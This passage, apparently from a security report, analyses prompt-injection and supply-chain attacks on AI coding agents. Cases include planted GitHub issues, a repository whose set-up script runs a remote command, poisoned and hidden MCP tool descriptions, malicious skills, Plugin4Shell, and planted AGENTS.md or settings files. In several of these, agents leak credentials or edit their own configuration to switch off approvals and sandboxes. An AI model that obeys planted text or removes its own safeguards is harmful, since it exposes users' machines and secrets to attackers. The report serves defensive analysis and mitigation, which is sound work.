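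Lisichkin demonstrated the chain on a copy of Google's job, with the agent's system prompt relaxed so it would reliably attempt the planted command. The test shows what would have happened if the model had complied, but not how often it would have complied under Google's original prompt. Lisichkin argues that an attacker could have rehearsed against a similar copy until some wording worked. In an earlier experiment, he tried to extract the login using only the two tools that Google meant to permit. The agent copied about 900 of the token's more than 3,000 characters into its log before it lost its place. Some risk would therefore have remained even if the list of permitted tools had worked, because an agent that can read a secret and print text in public can leak it.

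Google accepted the report on 11 June 2026, the day Lisichkin submitted it, and had made its main fixes by 17 June. It tightened the limits on tools, hid the login file from the agent, and restricted the impersonation right to a single account. Google explained that the cloud project was a dedicated sandbox for sorting Gemini CLI's issues, so the harm to Google itself would probably have been limited.

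Other organisations may have had more at stake, because the excessive permission came from a set-up script that Google distributed to anyone who wanted to run Gemini CLI in their own build jobs. Changing the script protects new users but does not revoke the permissions that earlier users granted when they ran the old version.

### A repository that looks clean

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), the outsider controls a whole repository. Hall and Engelbrecht work at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding flaws in AI products. They built a repository that looked like an ordinary software project and asked Claude Code to get it running. Anyone can publish such a repository and share the link in a tutorial or a job advertisement.

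Claude Code read the set-up notes, installed the project's requirements and tried to start the program. It stopped with an error message containing an instruction to initialise it first. Claude Code followed the instruction, which started a set-up script. The script looked up a text entry in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and ran its contents as a command. The researchers controlled the entry, and the command gave them a remote session on the developer's machine with the developer's permissions. The terminal showed only two lines, which indicated that the set-up had started and finished.

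The repository contained a script that ran whatever text a remote server returned. A careful reviewer would probably object to that whatever the text said, and a scanner could look for the same pattern. Hall and Engelbrecht nevertheless say that the repository contains no malicious code, that every file in it would pass review, and that no scanner would catch the attack. This is true of the harmful command, which was never in the repository and which an attacker could replace at any time.

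The case also resembles a Trojan horse, since a developer who followed the set-up notes by hand would have run the same script. The agent made the attack easier by running it as routine error recovery without showing the developer what the script would do. Training a model to ignore instructions that conflict with the user's wishes would help little here, because the user had asked for the project to be set up.

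Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a set-up command will run, including the contents of any scripts and anything those scripts fetch. Showing a script is straightforward, but showing what it will fetch is harder because the remote text can change after the agent checks it and before the script runs. Hall and Engelbrecht record no reply from Anthropic.

### Why security tools see only authorised actions

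Most security tools check who is acting or look for something known to be harmful. In the Sentry attack, the attacker holds a valid key for submitting errors. The agent then logs in to Sentry with the developer's credential, as usual, and runs a standard package installation command under the developer's account. An access-control system that checks each step separately allows them all. Tenet calls this an "Authorized Intent Chain".

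Stronger authentication does not change this. *Agentjacking* points out that MCP's authorization rules govern who can connect to a server and which token they can use. They can confirm that an error report came from Sentry's server, but not that the text in it can be trusted. In the GitHub demonstration, a second login step would have confirmed the owner's identity, but the agent would still have read the same issue.

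Malware scanners look for harmful code, but a planted issue is a few sentences of ordinary English. The GitHub attack used no malicious program. The 0DIN case did involve one, but it arrived only after a scanner would have examined the repository.

Tenet's further claim that its attack is "invisible to every security control" is too strong. The attack's package looked for credentials and then contacted a server that the developer's machine had no reason to contact. Some monitoring software can detect that behaviour, and a network rule that permits only approved destinations could have blocked the connection. These controls examine what a process does, so they work regardless of why the agent started it. They would have been less useful against the GitHub attack, because the private data left through GitHub, which the developer's agent needed to reach.

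### Who could have fixed each case

| Case | Data service | MCP server | Harness | Model's developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub issue exposes private data | Little, since a hostile issue can read like a normal request | Block credentials; offer a mode limited to one repository | Refuse access to a second repository in the same session | Make the model less likely to comply |
| False error report in Sentry | Block known attack text | Label outsiders' text and remove misleading formatting | Confine commands, or ask before running them | Make the model less likely to comply |
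| GitHub issue reaches Google's cloud project | Little, for the same reason as with other issues | Not involved | Enforce the list of tools and reject unknown settings | Make the model less likely to comply |
| 0DIN's repository | Remove the repository once someone reports it | Not involved | Show what set-up scripts contain and confine them | Train the model to inspect scripts before running them |

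The data services have the weakest options because they exist to accept text from strangers. In every case, the model's developer can, and probably should, make the model less likely to follow planted instructions, but cannot guarantee that it will ignore them. The harness has the most useful options because it handles both incoming text and the agent's actions.

Even so, a harness often cannot identify which actions a stranger prompted. Tenet has published free settings for Cursor and Claude Code that, as Callahan describes them, require a person's approval before the agent runs commands that came from external tools. Those commands can be hard to identify because the model may have reworded them or combined them with others before proposing them. Asking the model where a command came from is unreliable, since the attacker has just misled it. Unless the harness keeps its own record of origins,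 it has to treat all commands alike, either by requiring approval for each one or by confining them all.

The people who set up the agent are also partly responsible. In the GitHub demonstration, a narrower token would have prevented the agent from accessing the private repositories. Google's maintainers had set up a job to sort issues, which meant reading strangers' text, and had given it a cloud login with far more access than it needed.

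Google could correct most of this within a week because it made the model, the harness and the set-up script, and also ran the job. Responsibility for the Sentry attack is split between Sentry, the agents' vendors and each developer who connects the two, and Sentry's only reported change was a filter for one string. Google's problems were also easier to fix, because a setting that the harness ignores and a permission that is too broad are ordinary defects. The fixes limit what an attacker can achieve through an issue, but the agent still has to read issues written by strangers in order to sort them.

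## Instructions carried by tool descriptions, plugins and skills

In the GitHub and Sentry attacks, the developer had installed legitimate tools, but an outsider wrote some of the data the tools returned. An outsider can also supply the tool itself, or the documentation the model relies on to use it. The harness then loads the outsider's text as part of the agent's configuration, next to the vendor's instructions, so the model receives it as guidance on how to work rather than as something to look into, like a bug report.

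The four premises of the common cause still apply when text in a tool description, plugin or skill misleads the model. The user chose to install the tool, but someone who installs a currency converter has not agreed to let its author direct the agent's other work.

### Poisoned descriptions, rug pulls and shadowing

Tool descriptions enter the context before the model calls any tool, because the model needs them to choose one. Rashidi (2026) explains in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that clients typically show this text to the user once, in an approval dialog, and then send it to the model on every turn. A description can therefore influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. Claude Code holds back full definitions, which reduces this exposure but does not eliminate it.

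Tool poisoning means putting instructions to the model in a tool's name, description or schema. In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) used a tool that adds two numbers. Its description instructed the model to read credential files first and pass their contents in an extra field. The tool's code did almost nothing except add the numbers, because the model handed over the credentials when it filled in that field.

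Poisoned tool descriptions matter most for remote servers. A malicious local server usually runs under the user's account and could read the user's credentials directly. A remote server has no access to the user's disk, but a poisoned description gives its author a way to reach the disk through the agent.

In a rug pull, a server presents a harmless tool definition for the user to approve, then changes it later. MCP lets a server notify the client that its tools have changed so that the client can update its list. But as Rashidi points out, the protocol does not require the client to ask for the user's approval again.

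Shadowing occurs when text from one server changes how the agent uses another server's tools. In Rashidi's example, the description of a unit converter includes an instruction to copy every email to an outsider whenever the model uses a separate, trusted email tool. The email server works correctly and receives a valid request, so its owner has little chance of noticing. Some writers also use "shadowing" for a tool that takes the name of a trusted one to receive its calls, which requires no instructions. A rug pull can introduce shadowing if a server adds the text about another server's tool after it has been approved.

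### Seven clients and four poisoned tools

Huang and colleagues tested seven AI development clients in November 2025 and published the comparison in March 2026. They connected each client to a malicious server on an isolated machine and made an ordinary request, such as adding two numbers. The first of four tools was designed to obtain private files, and the second claimed top priority so that it could log everything the user did with other tools. The third was designed to make the client display a link with a hidden destination, and the fourth to have a script downloaded and run. "Partial" in the table means the attack ran with warnings or limits.

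| Client and version | Model | Private files | Logging | Deceptive link | Remote script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Desktop 0.14.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code 2.0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Several, on default settings | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline 3.34.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
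| Continue 1.2.10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI 0.9.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow 1.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

Cursor produced four of the five unsafe results, but some of the ratings are hard to interpret. Claude Code and Gemini CLI were safe from deceptive links only because they run in a terminal, which showed no clickable links. Cursor and Cline ran the remote script when "explicitly instructed", so the poisoned description alone may not have been enough. The paper is inconsistent about Cursor's file test. In the text, the user approved the file access, but in the table of results, the user saw only a request to add numbers. Huang and colleagues also rank Cline among the two most secure clients, even though it failed against the most damaging of the four attacks.

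The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the client from those of the model. Cursor chose among several models, so its failures could come from the client, the model or both. The client made some difference, because Claude Desktop and Claude Code ran the same model and got different results on two tests.

Most of the refusals nevertheless came from the model. None of the clients systematically checked tool descriptions, though Cline and Gemini CLI checked them in part. Huang and colleagues did not test sandboxes. The named models are all at least a year old, and newer ones would probably refuse more often. A developer who switches to a cheaper model might lose that protection without changing anything else in the client.

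### What the user approves and what the model reads

Approval protects a user only if the dialog shows the text that the model will receive. In a July 2026 study, Rashidi hid an instruction in the description of a code-formatting tool by writing it in obsolete Unicode characters that have no visible shape. Screens typically show nothing where these characters occur, so the approval dialog would not show the instruction, but the model would still receive it.

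This was one of eight techniques that Rashidi tried with a working MCP client and server. The other seven used ordinary characters to place hostile text in descriptions, schemas, tool names, error messages and a definition that changed after approval. All eight reached the text that a client would pass to its model. A simple keyword filter missed four, and of these only the hidden characters were also missing from the view that a person would approve. The other three were readable but did not look like commands. One was a default setting that switched off a test runner's sandbox.

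Rashidi simulated the approval view by removing invisible characters, and tested no commercial client or language model. The study shows that MCP allows the text a user approves to differ from the text the model receives, but not how many products have this gap or how often a model would obey the text it receives. The results were identical across three server libraries, which suggests that the gap comes from the protocol, although two of the three belong to the same official software kit. Rashidi also reports that none of the eight techniques forced a new approval, but only one of them changed a definition after approval, so only that one tested whether a change would force one.

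Clients could close the gap fairly easily by showing a placeholder for any character they cannot display, or by rejecting the description. Plain text can also go unnoticed. Huang and colleagues found that only Cline displayed all of a tool's inputs prominently, while Cursor and Langflow hid or cut off much of what a user would need to see. Even a complete display helps only if the user reads it and recognises the danger.

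### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads when a task needs it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and made the format an open standard that December. Several dozen products have since adopted it, including Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI.

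An agent loads a skill in stages. At start-up, the harness puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. When the model selects a skill for the user's request, it reads the full instructions, and it opens other files in the skill's folder as needed. If the instructions call for a script, the agent runs it and only the output enters the model's context, so the model may never read the code.

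Training a model to rank instructions by source does little against a malicious skill, because a skill's text has the same authority as the system prompt. The user also installed the skill so that the agent would follow it. A legitimate skill for publishing software might include instructions to read a credential and contact an outside server, the same steps a malicious skill would include.

One experiment suggests that agents often comply with malicious instructions in skill files. According to Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026), Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 such files and reported success rates of about 96% on Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% on Qwen Code. These products normally run Google's and Alibaba's models, so the rates may not carry over to Claude Code or Codex.

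Li and colleagues also describe a consent gap. The user approves the skill's contents at installation, but the approval is tied to the skill's identity, so it still applies after the contents change. An author, or someone who takes over the author's account, can change the instructions and keep the permission. A skill that can write files could also alter the project's standing instructions and so affect sessions in which the agent never loads the skill.

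### How many skills are dangerous

Surveys of public skills have produced figures from 0.16% to 52.1%, largely because they count different things.

The highest figure comes from the security vendor PromptArmor, which examined 1,046,413 skills and found that 52.1% include an external package or web address. The figure measures exposure to content that someone could change later. Many of these skills must be harmless, since ordinary software also uses other people's packages and links to documentation.

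*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of the skills it analysed, a figure that is now widely quoted. The survey collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after filtering. Li and colleagues apply the percentage to all 42,447. The survey counted 14 patterns, which include careless practices as well as signs of attack, so a skill with a weakness is not necessarily malicious. Skills had existed for only about two months when the sample was collected, and the survey warns that the rate is likely to change.

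The lowest figure is for skills that researchers observed behaving maliciously. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites a follow-up study that checked the behaviour of 98,380 skills, and the security vendor Mondoo reports that a February 2026 study confirmed 157 as malicious. The descriptions are similar enough that both probably refer to the same study, which would put the rate at about 0.16%. One malicious skill was presented as a workflow automation tool but collected login keys and sent them to an outside server.

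The low rate is only partly reassuring, because a single campaign can raise it quickly and malicious skills do more harm when they are popular. Li and colleagues list a February 2026 campaign that compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace, more than seven times the number of confirmed cases in the follow-up. Another campaign, in July 2026, stole credentials from developers' machines and build systems and reached more than 1.7 million installations before it was disrupted.

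Automatic scanners disagree too often to establish how many skills are unsafe. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) compared two scanners, VirusTotal and SkillSpector, on software-engineering skills from the marketplace ClawHub. Both flagged 19.6% of the skills, VirusTotal alone flagged another 11.4%, and SkillSpector alone flagged another 17.3%. At least one scanner therefore flagged nearly half the skills, but both flagged only about 40% of those.

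### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

A plugin bundles several additions to an agent. In August 2026, GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and others published a shared format for packaging skills and MCP servers (GitHub, *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app*, 2026). Red Hat (2026) warns that every component of a plugin inherits all the user's permissions. The user consents to the installation as a whole, not to each script or server that the plugin may later start.

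Marketplaces often hold only a link to the author's repository. *Context Matters* (2026), a survey of 238,180 skills, found that GitHub hosts most of them, and demonstrated that attackers could hijack skills listed in two marketplaces. Whoever takes over a repository can change what the next user installs. To prevent this, a marketplace can pin a plugin to a reviewed version by recording its commit hash, which identifies one snapshot of the code.

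AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, reports that four major coding agents did not properly enforce such pins. Each agent requested the pinned version but never checked that it had received it. Because of an ambiguity in how the version-control program Git interprets names, someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, which ran with the user's permissions, while the pin still appeared to work.

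The attacker must already control the repository, for example through a maintainer's stolen account, and the victim must use a plugin from it. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does nothing when it happens. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and says its customers were not affected. It describes Plugin4Shell as the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier report of 925 hijacked skills.

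The repair is small. As Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains, the agent has to compare the code it received with the pin and stop if they differ. The vendors' responses varied:

| Product | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June 2026 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by early October |
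| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages. The Codex changelog lists the new check, but the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 do not mention one, so the evidence for that fix is AIR's statement that Anthropic confirmed it. GitHub's documentation says that a pinned plugin stays the same even if its repository changes, but this guarantee failed. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE, so a company that relies on the CVE catalogue to decide what to update would have missed it. None of the four vendors had published an advisory by then.

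Plugin4Shell does not fit the common cause, because it can succeed without deceiving a model. The harness fails to verify a download and installs the wrong code, which then runs by itself, like a Trojan horse in a malicious dependency. This does not require premise 2, that the model may treat an outsider's text as instructions, so even a model that never followed planted instructions would not prevent it. If the attacker changed only the plugin's skills or tool descriptions, the harm would depend on the model following the altered text. The common cause would explain that step, but the fix for the installation bug would still be to check the pin.

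### What pinning, signing and review can establish

A pin that the harness checks guarantees that the version in use is the one someone reviewed, which stops a rug pull in a plugin's files. For MCP tools, Rashidi proposes that the client store a hash of the approved definition and ask for approval again if it changes. A remote server can still change its behavior without changing the description, and pinning does not protect against a description that was already poisoned when it was approved. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone reviews the new version, which gives users a reason to approve updates without reading them.

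A signature shows that a definition came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. Rashidi cites a proposal by Bhatt and colleagues to combine authenticated identities for tool authors with access policies, to stop impostor tools and rug pulls. Signing would have helped against Plugin4Shell if the attacker had taken over the repository but not the maintainer's key, and the agents had checked the signature. It would not have helped against a maintainer who turned malicious. Nor does it prevent shadowing by a known author, whose signature on the unit converter would be valid.

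Registry review is the only one of these defences that examines whether the text is safe to follow, and it is difficult to do well. AIR tested several scanners with a skill that contained no harmful instructions but told the agent to follow set-up documentation on a website that AIR controlled (The Hacker News, 2026). Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA passed it because they examined only the files in the package. AIR had also made the skill look more popular than it was by adding it to a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises people to read any outside pages that a skill refers to, but a page can change after the review. Pinning the skill would not have prevented such a change, because the pin covers the link and not the contents of the page.

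Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* describes a scanner that combines language models with fixed rules and rates downloads from unknown domains as critical. A strict version of that rule would affect the many legitimate skills that use outside content.

Reviewers also need to know what a skill is supposed to do before they can tell whether it does too much. Li and colleagues contrast skills with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024. Each plugin had to declare its operations in advance and could perform no others. Its code ran on the provider's servers, and OpenAI reviewed the plugin before publication. A skill can declare which tools it needs, but the standard does not require the harness to enforce the declaration. Claude Code applies it, while Anthropic's kit for building agents ignores it, so the same reviewed skill can have much broader access in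 one product than in another.

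## Project and settings files that work as code

Developers decide whether to install a skill or a plugin, but other files can direct an agent without any such decision, because the harness reads them from the folder where the agent starts or from the user's home folder. These files can set the agent's instructions, its permissions or the programs that start with it. They look like data, and people rarely review them as closely as program code.

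| File | What it sets | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md | What the model receives as standing instructions | When a session starts in the folder |
| Agent settings | Which actions need approval, and which scripts run automatically | Immediately or at the next session |
| MCP configuration | Which servers the harness starts | When the harness loads the file |
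| Editor settings and tasks | Which programs the editor runs | Often when someone opens the folder |
| Git configuration | Which helper programs Git runs | When the agent or the user runs Git |

An outsider's text can reach such a file in two ways. The first is when the file arrives with a project. Opening a crafted project in Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in agent, was enough to run an attacker's code, according to AWS's *Arbitrary code execution via crafted project files in Kiro IDE* (2026). In September 2026, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws in seven agents that let a project's Git configuration run commands. Four of the flaws had no fix at the time.

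In the other, the agent writes the file itself after reading planted text. This is serious because the model has to be deceived only once. Planted text on a web page normally affects one session, and the model can refuse each harmful step. Once the text is saved as a setting, ordinary code in the harness or the editor acts on it every time, so the attack no longer depends on premise 2 (that the model may follow an outsider's instructions).

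A planted instruction file still works only if the model complies, but the model receives it again in every new session. Daniel Vaughan's *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) adds that the file's contents survive when the harness summarises a long conversation. Getting the agent to change this file does not seem hard. Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) reports that Singh, Yang and Chen at Concordia University wrote 696 hostile variants of six issues from two open-source projects, and that attacks aimed at the instruction file succeeded 79% of the time.

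Malicious settings can also remain after the usual clean-up. CoderLegion describes a worm that spread through a malicious package and added a start-up script to coding agents' settings. Removing the package left the script in place, and it ran again when the developer next opened the project.

### A setting that turned off Copilot's approvals

In 2025, GitHub Copilot's agent in the Visual Studio Code editor could create and change files in the project folder without asking, and it saved its edits straight to disk instead of presenting them for review. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* reports that one of the files it could change held an experimental setting that approved every tool call automatically. The setting was in the standard version of the editor.

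The attack starts with text planted in a source file, an issue, a web page or a tool's output. The text leads the agent to add the setting, which takes effect immediately, and then to run a shell command. Copilot would normally have asked the user before running the command. That prompt worked as designed, but the agent could turn it off with an edit that needed no permission.

Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the problem and fixed it in its August security updates as CVE-2025-53773. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzouk had also found it independently. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the official catalogue entry, includes a mid-August assessment that found no known exploitation.

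In a November 2025 post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* page, Marzouk announced that he had bypassed the August fix and that Microsoft had released a second fix, CVE-2025-64660. The August fix had protected one file, but his bypass worked because the editor still accepted the same kind of instruction from a workspace file, which groups several folders and can carry its own settings.

### Why an MCP entry is equivalent to a command

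The host starts a local MCP server by running the command in the server's configuration entry, and only then requests the server's list of tools. The program therefore runs before the model receives a tool description or chooses a tool. If the program isn't a working MCP server and never responds, the connection fails, but the program has already run with the user's permissions.

Criminals have exploited settings files without deceiving any model. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes Trojan horse servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. Victims added the servers to their own settings files. On Windows, before the agent made its first tool call, the servers launched programs that stole data and hijacked the clipboard.

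If an agent can add servers to its own MCP configuration, a stranger's text can make it do so. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes an attack on Kiro that Fishbein, of the security company Intezer, developed with Eran Segal of Kodem Security. They hid instructions in a page that looked like ordinary software documentation. Kiro fetched the page with the user's permission, then added a new server to its MCP configuration without asking. It reloaded the file and started the server, which was the attackers' program. Kiro sometimes showed a pop-up about the changed configuration, but it reloaded the file whatever the user answered.

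The attack worked within one or two attempts, and it showed that the harness had no check of its own once the model complied. However, the request to Kiro in the demonstration was to fetch the page "and follow the instructions", which made compliance much more likely. Fishbein says that a routine request to summarise a page would also be enough. That may be true, but the demonstration doesn't show how often it would work.

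Fishbein and Segal reported the flaw in February 2026. AWS told them in April that it had deployed a fix, and they confirmed that version 0.11.130 included the fix. AWS chose not to issue a CVE.

AWS did issue a CVE for a related flaw in Kiro. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a bulletin from 2 June, credits the security company Cymulate and concerns files such as the editor's task list, which can run commands when someone opens a folder. GCVE (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10. This flaw and the MCP configuration flaw both arose because Kiro's file-writing tool could change files that other parts of the product would execute. The MCP configuration flaw has no CVE entry, but updating to a current 0.11 release fixed both.

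AWS had also received a warning about this kind of file. Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes tests on Kiro's release day in July 2025, in which planted text got the agent to add a malicious MCP server or write rules allowing any shell command. AWS fixed those problems by early August 2025, also without a CVE. Half a year later, Fishbein and Segal got Kiro to write an MCP configuration again. The earlier report gives a path for the file inside the project, while theirs gives one in the user's home folder, so the first fix may have covered only one of these locations.

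### Systemic flaw or expected behaviour

In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that the fault lay in MCP itself. Its *Arbitrary Command Execution (RCE) on any system* calls it a "critical, systemic vulnerability" that exposed software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. OX asked Anthropic to change the design, but Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". According to Claw Times, Anthropic also holds that developers who build on MCP are responsible for checking the input.

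The disagreement concerns the official MCP software libraries. Tom's Hardware explains that these libraries pass a server's start command to the operating system without checking it, and that products built on them do the same. The danger depends on who can supply the command. In a desktop application it usually comes from the user, but in a web application that lets visitors set up MCP servers, a visitor may be able to run programs on the company's machine.

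The security company ARMO made the fullest case for Anthropic's side, and it is a good one. As Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises it, starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing a package, and teams should vet servers as they vet packages. A function meant to start programs has to start them. The library also can't determine whether a command came from the user, a website visitor or a deceived agent. Only the application has the information needed to decide which commands to reject.

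OX's best argument is about the library's defaults. Patch Day Alert counts at least 14 CVEs that resulted from the pattern, and OX found it in products including LangFlow, Flowise, LiteLLM, Cursor and Windsurf. When so many teams make the same mistake with the same library, the library may make the mistake too easy. A safer default in the library would also apply to products whose developers never think about the problem.

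flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX proposed. Libraries would start servers only from a declared manifest instead of a free-form command, and would block high-risk programs by default. Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before building commands from changing input. Marketplaces would require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they had verified.

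The labelled mode looks the most useful, since it would make the author of a web application notice the risk with little inconvenience to anyone else. Blocking risky programs would help less, because the malicious entry in Fishbein's demonstration started Node.js, a standard program for running JavaScript that many legitimate servers need. A signed manifest has the same limits as other signatures.

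OX's argument is more persuasive about the default than about the scale. The download and server figures count all software that contains the mechanism, but many of those installations only ever start servers that their owners chose. ARMO's comparison with packages is fair for those installations. It does not fit the Kiro case, where the user never decided to install anything, but the check missing there should have been in Kiro rather than in the protocol.

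### Old editor features and a new writer

Ari Marzouk's IDEsaster research, published in December 2025, showed that the problem extends well beyond the agent's own settings. (An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with tools for building and testing.) Marzouk reported more than 30 flaws across AI coding products, 24 of which had received CVEs. In the attacks, planted text misled the model, the agent used a tool that needed no approval, and a long-standing feature of the editor caused the damage.

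Some editors let a project's settings choose which program checks its code, because different projects use different versions of a language. For years, only someone who could already edit the developer's files could change this setting, and that person had easier ways to cause harm. A coding agent can write both a program and the setting that points to it, so an agent acting on a stranger's text can now cause the editor to run a program the user has never seen.

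Another editor feature can leak data without running any code. Editors can check the structure of a data file against a description that they automatically download from a web address given in the file. If the agent writes a file with private information in that address, the editor sends the information to whoever runs the website. Because the editor makes the request, a rule that covers only the agent's network requests would miss the leak.

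Neither feature was a bug when its designers added it, because they assumed that a person, or a program the person had chosen to run, would write the project's files. The products Marzouk tested kept the features but added an AI agent that can write those files and that strangers can influence. Because many AI editors share the same underlying code, one overlooked feature can affect several companies' products. For example, Embrace The Red told Microsoft about the task list in 2025, and AWS cited it as the example for CVE-2026-10591 a year later.

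By July 2026, the company AppSentinels had found the same sequence in at least eight major coding tools, according to Hyrax (2026). Untrusted content reaches the agent, the agent treats it as an instruction, a configuration file changes, a safeguard is relaxed and commands run. Microsoft and AWS both treated the unapproved write as a defect, and they could fix it without making the model harder to deceive. Hyrax is therefore too generous to the vendors in saying that every step is intended behaviour.

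### An instruction file in the downloads folder

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described a case that combined the two entry routes. Forever, which sells monitoring for AI agents, had stopped an agent on a customer's machine from installing a known malicious package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder, where the customer had started the agent. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, and nobody knew how it had got there.

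Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, showed one possible route, in which a web page saves a file to the downloads folder without a click and chooses its name and contents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports tests by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file and showed only a notification, while Brave asked first. The user then has to start an agent in that folder, which people do to sort their downloads or to work on something they have just saved.

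Forever tested Codex with the real attacker's file on an isolated virtual machine. The file contained instructions to add an MCP server to the settings that apply to every Codex session on the computer, so the attacker's command would run again in later sessions, in any folder. It also contained instructions to open a second session with approvals and the sandbox switched off. The attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. David notes that most of these runs used a harmless program in place of the malicious package, which Forever ran only once. The substitution probably made little difference to whether Codex changed its settings.

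In an instruction file they wrote for Claude Code, the researchers asked the agent to send its model requests through a supposed company gateway, which was in fact their own server. The requests carried the user's login token, and the server could reply in the model's place with commands for the harness to run.

This version reportedly worked about half the time, but accounts differ on what it achieved. David says that the token leaked. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) says that the attack reached code execution, and that a variant did so within the same session about a fifth of the time. If VPNLab.io is right, the token must have leaked at least as often as code ran, since the commands came through the same redirected connection. Either way, the two products' rates don't show which is safer, because the files contained different instructions.

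Forever also reports that about half its customers run an agent in the downloads folder. Those customers are companies, so the figure doesn't mean that half of developers do this. The same AGENTS.md file can now affect more products. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that since September 2026 Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a folder has no CLAUDE.md.

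OpenAI and Anthropic could do more than Forever suggests. It concludes that "there is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch", because the agents followed an instruction file as designed. Yet Forever also notes that operating systems block downloaded programs until the user approves them. Windows and macOS do this by marking files that came from the internet. A harness could check for the same mark before loading an instruction file, or simply ignore such files in the downloads folder. It could also refuse to let an agent change machine-wide settings. VPNLab.io reports that neither company commented on the research, and that both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder.

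### What trusting a folder authorises

Many coding tools ask whether the user trusts a folder before they apply its settings. Vendors can then say that the user consented to anything the folder does afterwards. This is somewhat reasonable, since developers have always run build files from other people's projects, and a build file can contain any command. In *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, Waizman (2026) compares how Codex treats a project's instruction file to how developers treat build files, as configuration they implicitly trust.

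The dialog typically shows the folder's location and a general warning, and the user probably takes it as a question about the project's author. Few people would guess that saying yes can also authorise the tool to start the project's MCP servers, run its scripts and apply its permission settings. In Kiro, according to Fishbein, a trusted workspace also gets Autopilot mode by default, which lets the agent work with fewer interruptions.

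A user who trusts a project has not agreed to let every part of it run code. AWS's *CVE-2026-5429* (2026) describes how a project could run code in Kiro through a maliciously named colour theme. The user had to trust the workspace first, but AWS still treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it.

The trust warning also comes too early, before the user has looked at the project. Asking the agent to inspect the project first may be no safer. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack in which a user asked an agent to test a project's security, and the agent ran a malicious program because the readme file recommended it. In Claude Code, a project's agent settings or MCP configuration will trigger the trust warning, but a readme file will not. Anthropic had released three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files, but none of them stopped this attack.

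A developer's decision to trust a folder doesn't account for text that arrives later. In the Copilot attack, the developer could have been right to trust the project, since the hostile text might come from an issue or a web page and the agent wrote the dangerous setting itself. The downloads folder is an extreme case because its contents change constantly. Agents that run unattended also have nobody to ask whether a folder should be trusted. Waizman found that Codex's non-interactive mode followed instructions in a project's AGENTS.md before it began the user's task.

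A more informative dialog would list what the folder will change, including each program it will start and each approval it will remove, and reappear if any of those items changed. This wouldn't help much with instruction files, because their effects depend on how the model interprets them, but a user can reasonably judge a request to start one named program.

### Protected settings and approval for new servers

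The direct defence is to stop the agent from changing its own settings. The harness can refuse such writes or require a person's approval. Because the rule is ordinary code, it holds even if the model is completely deceived. It would have blocked the settings change that the original Copilot attack and Fishbein's attack on Kiro relied on. It inconveniences users little, since a coding task rarely requires the agent to change its own permissions.

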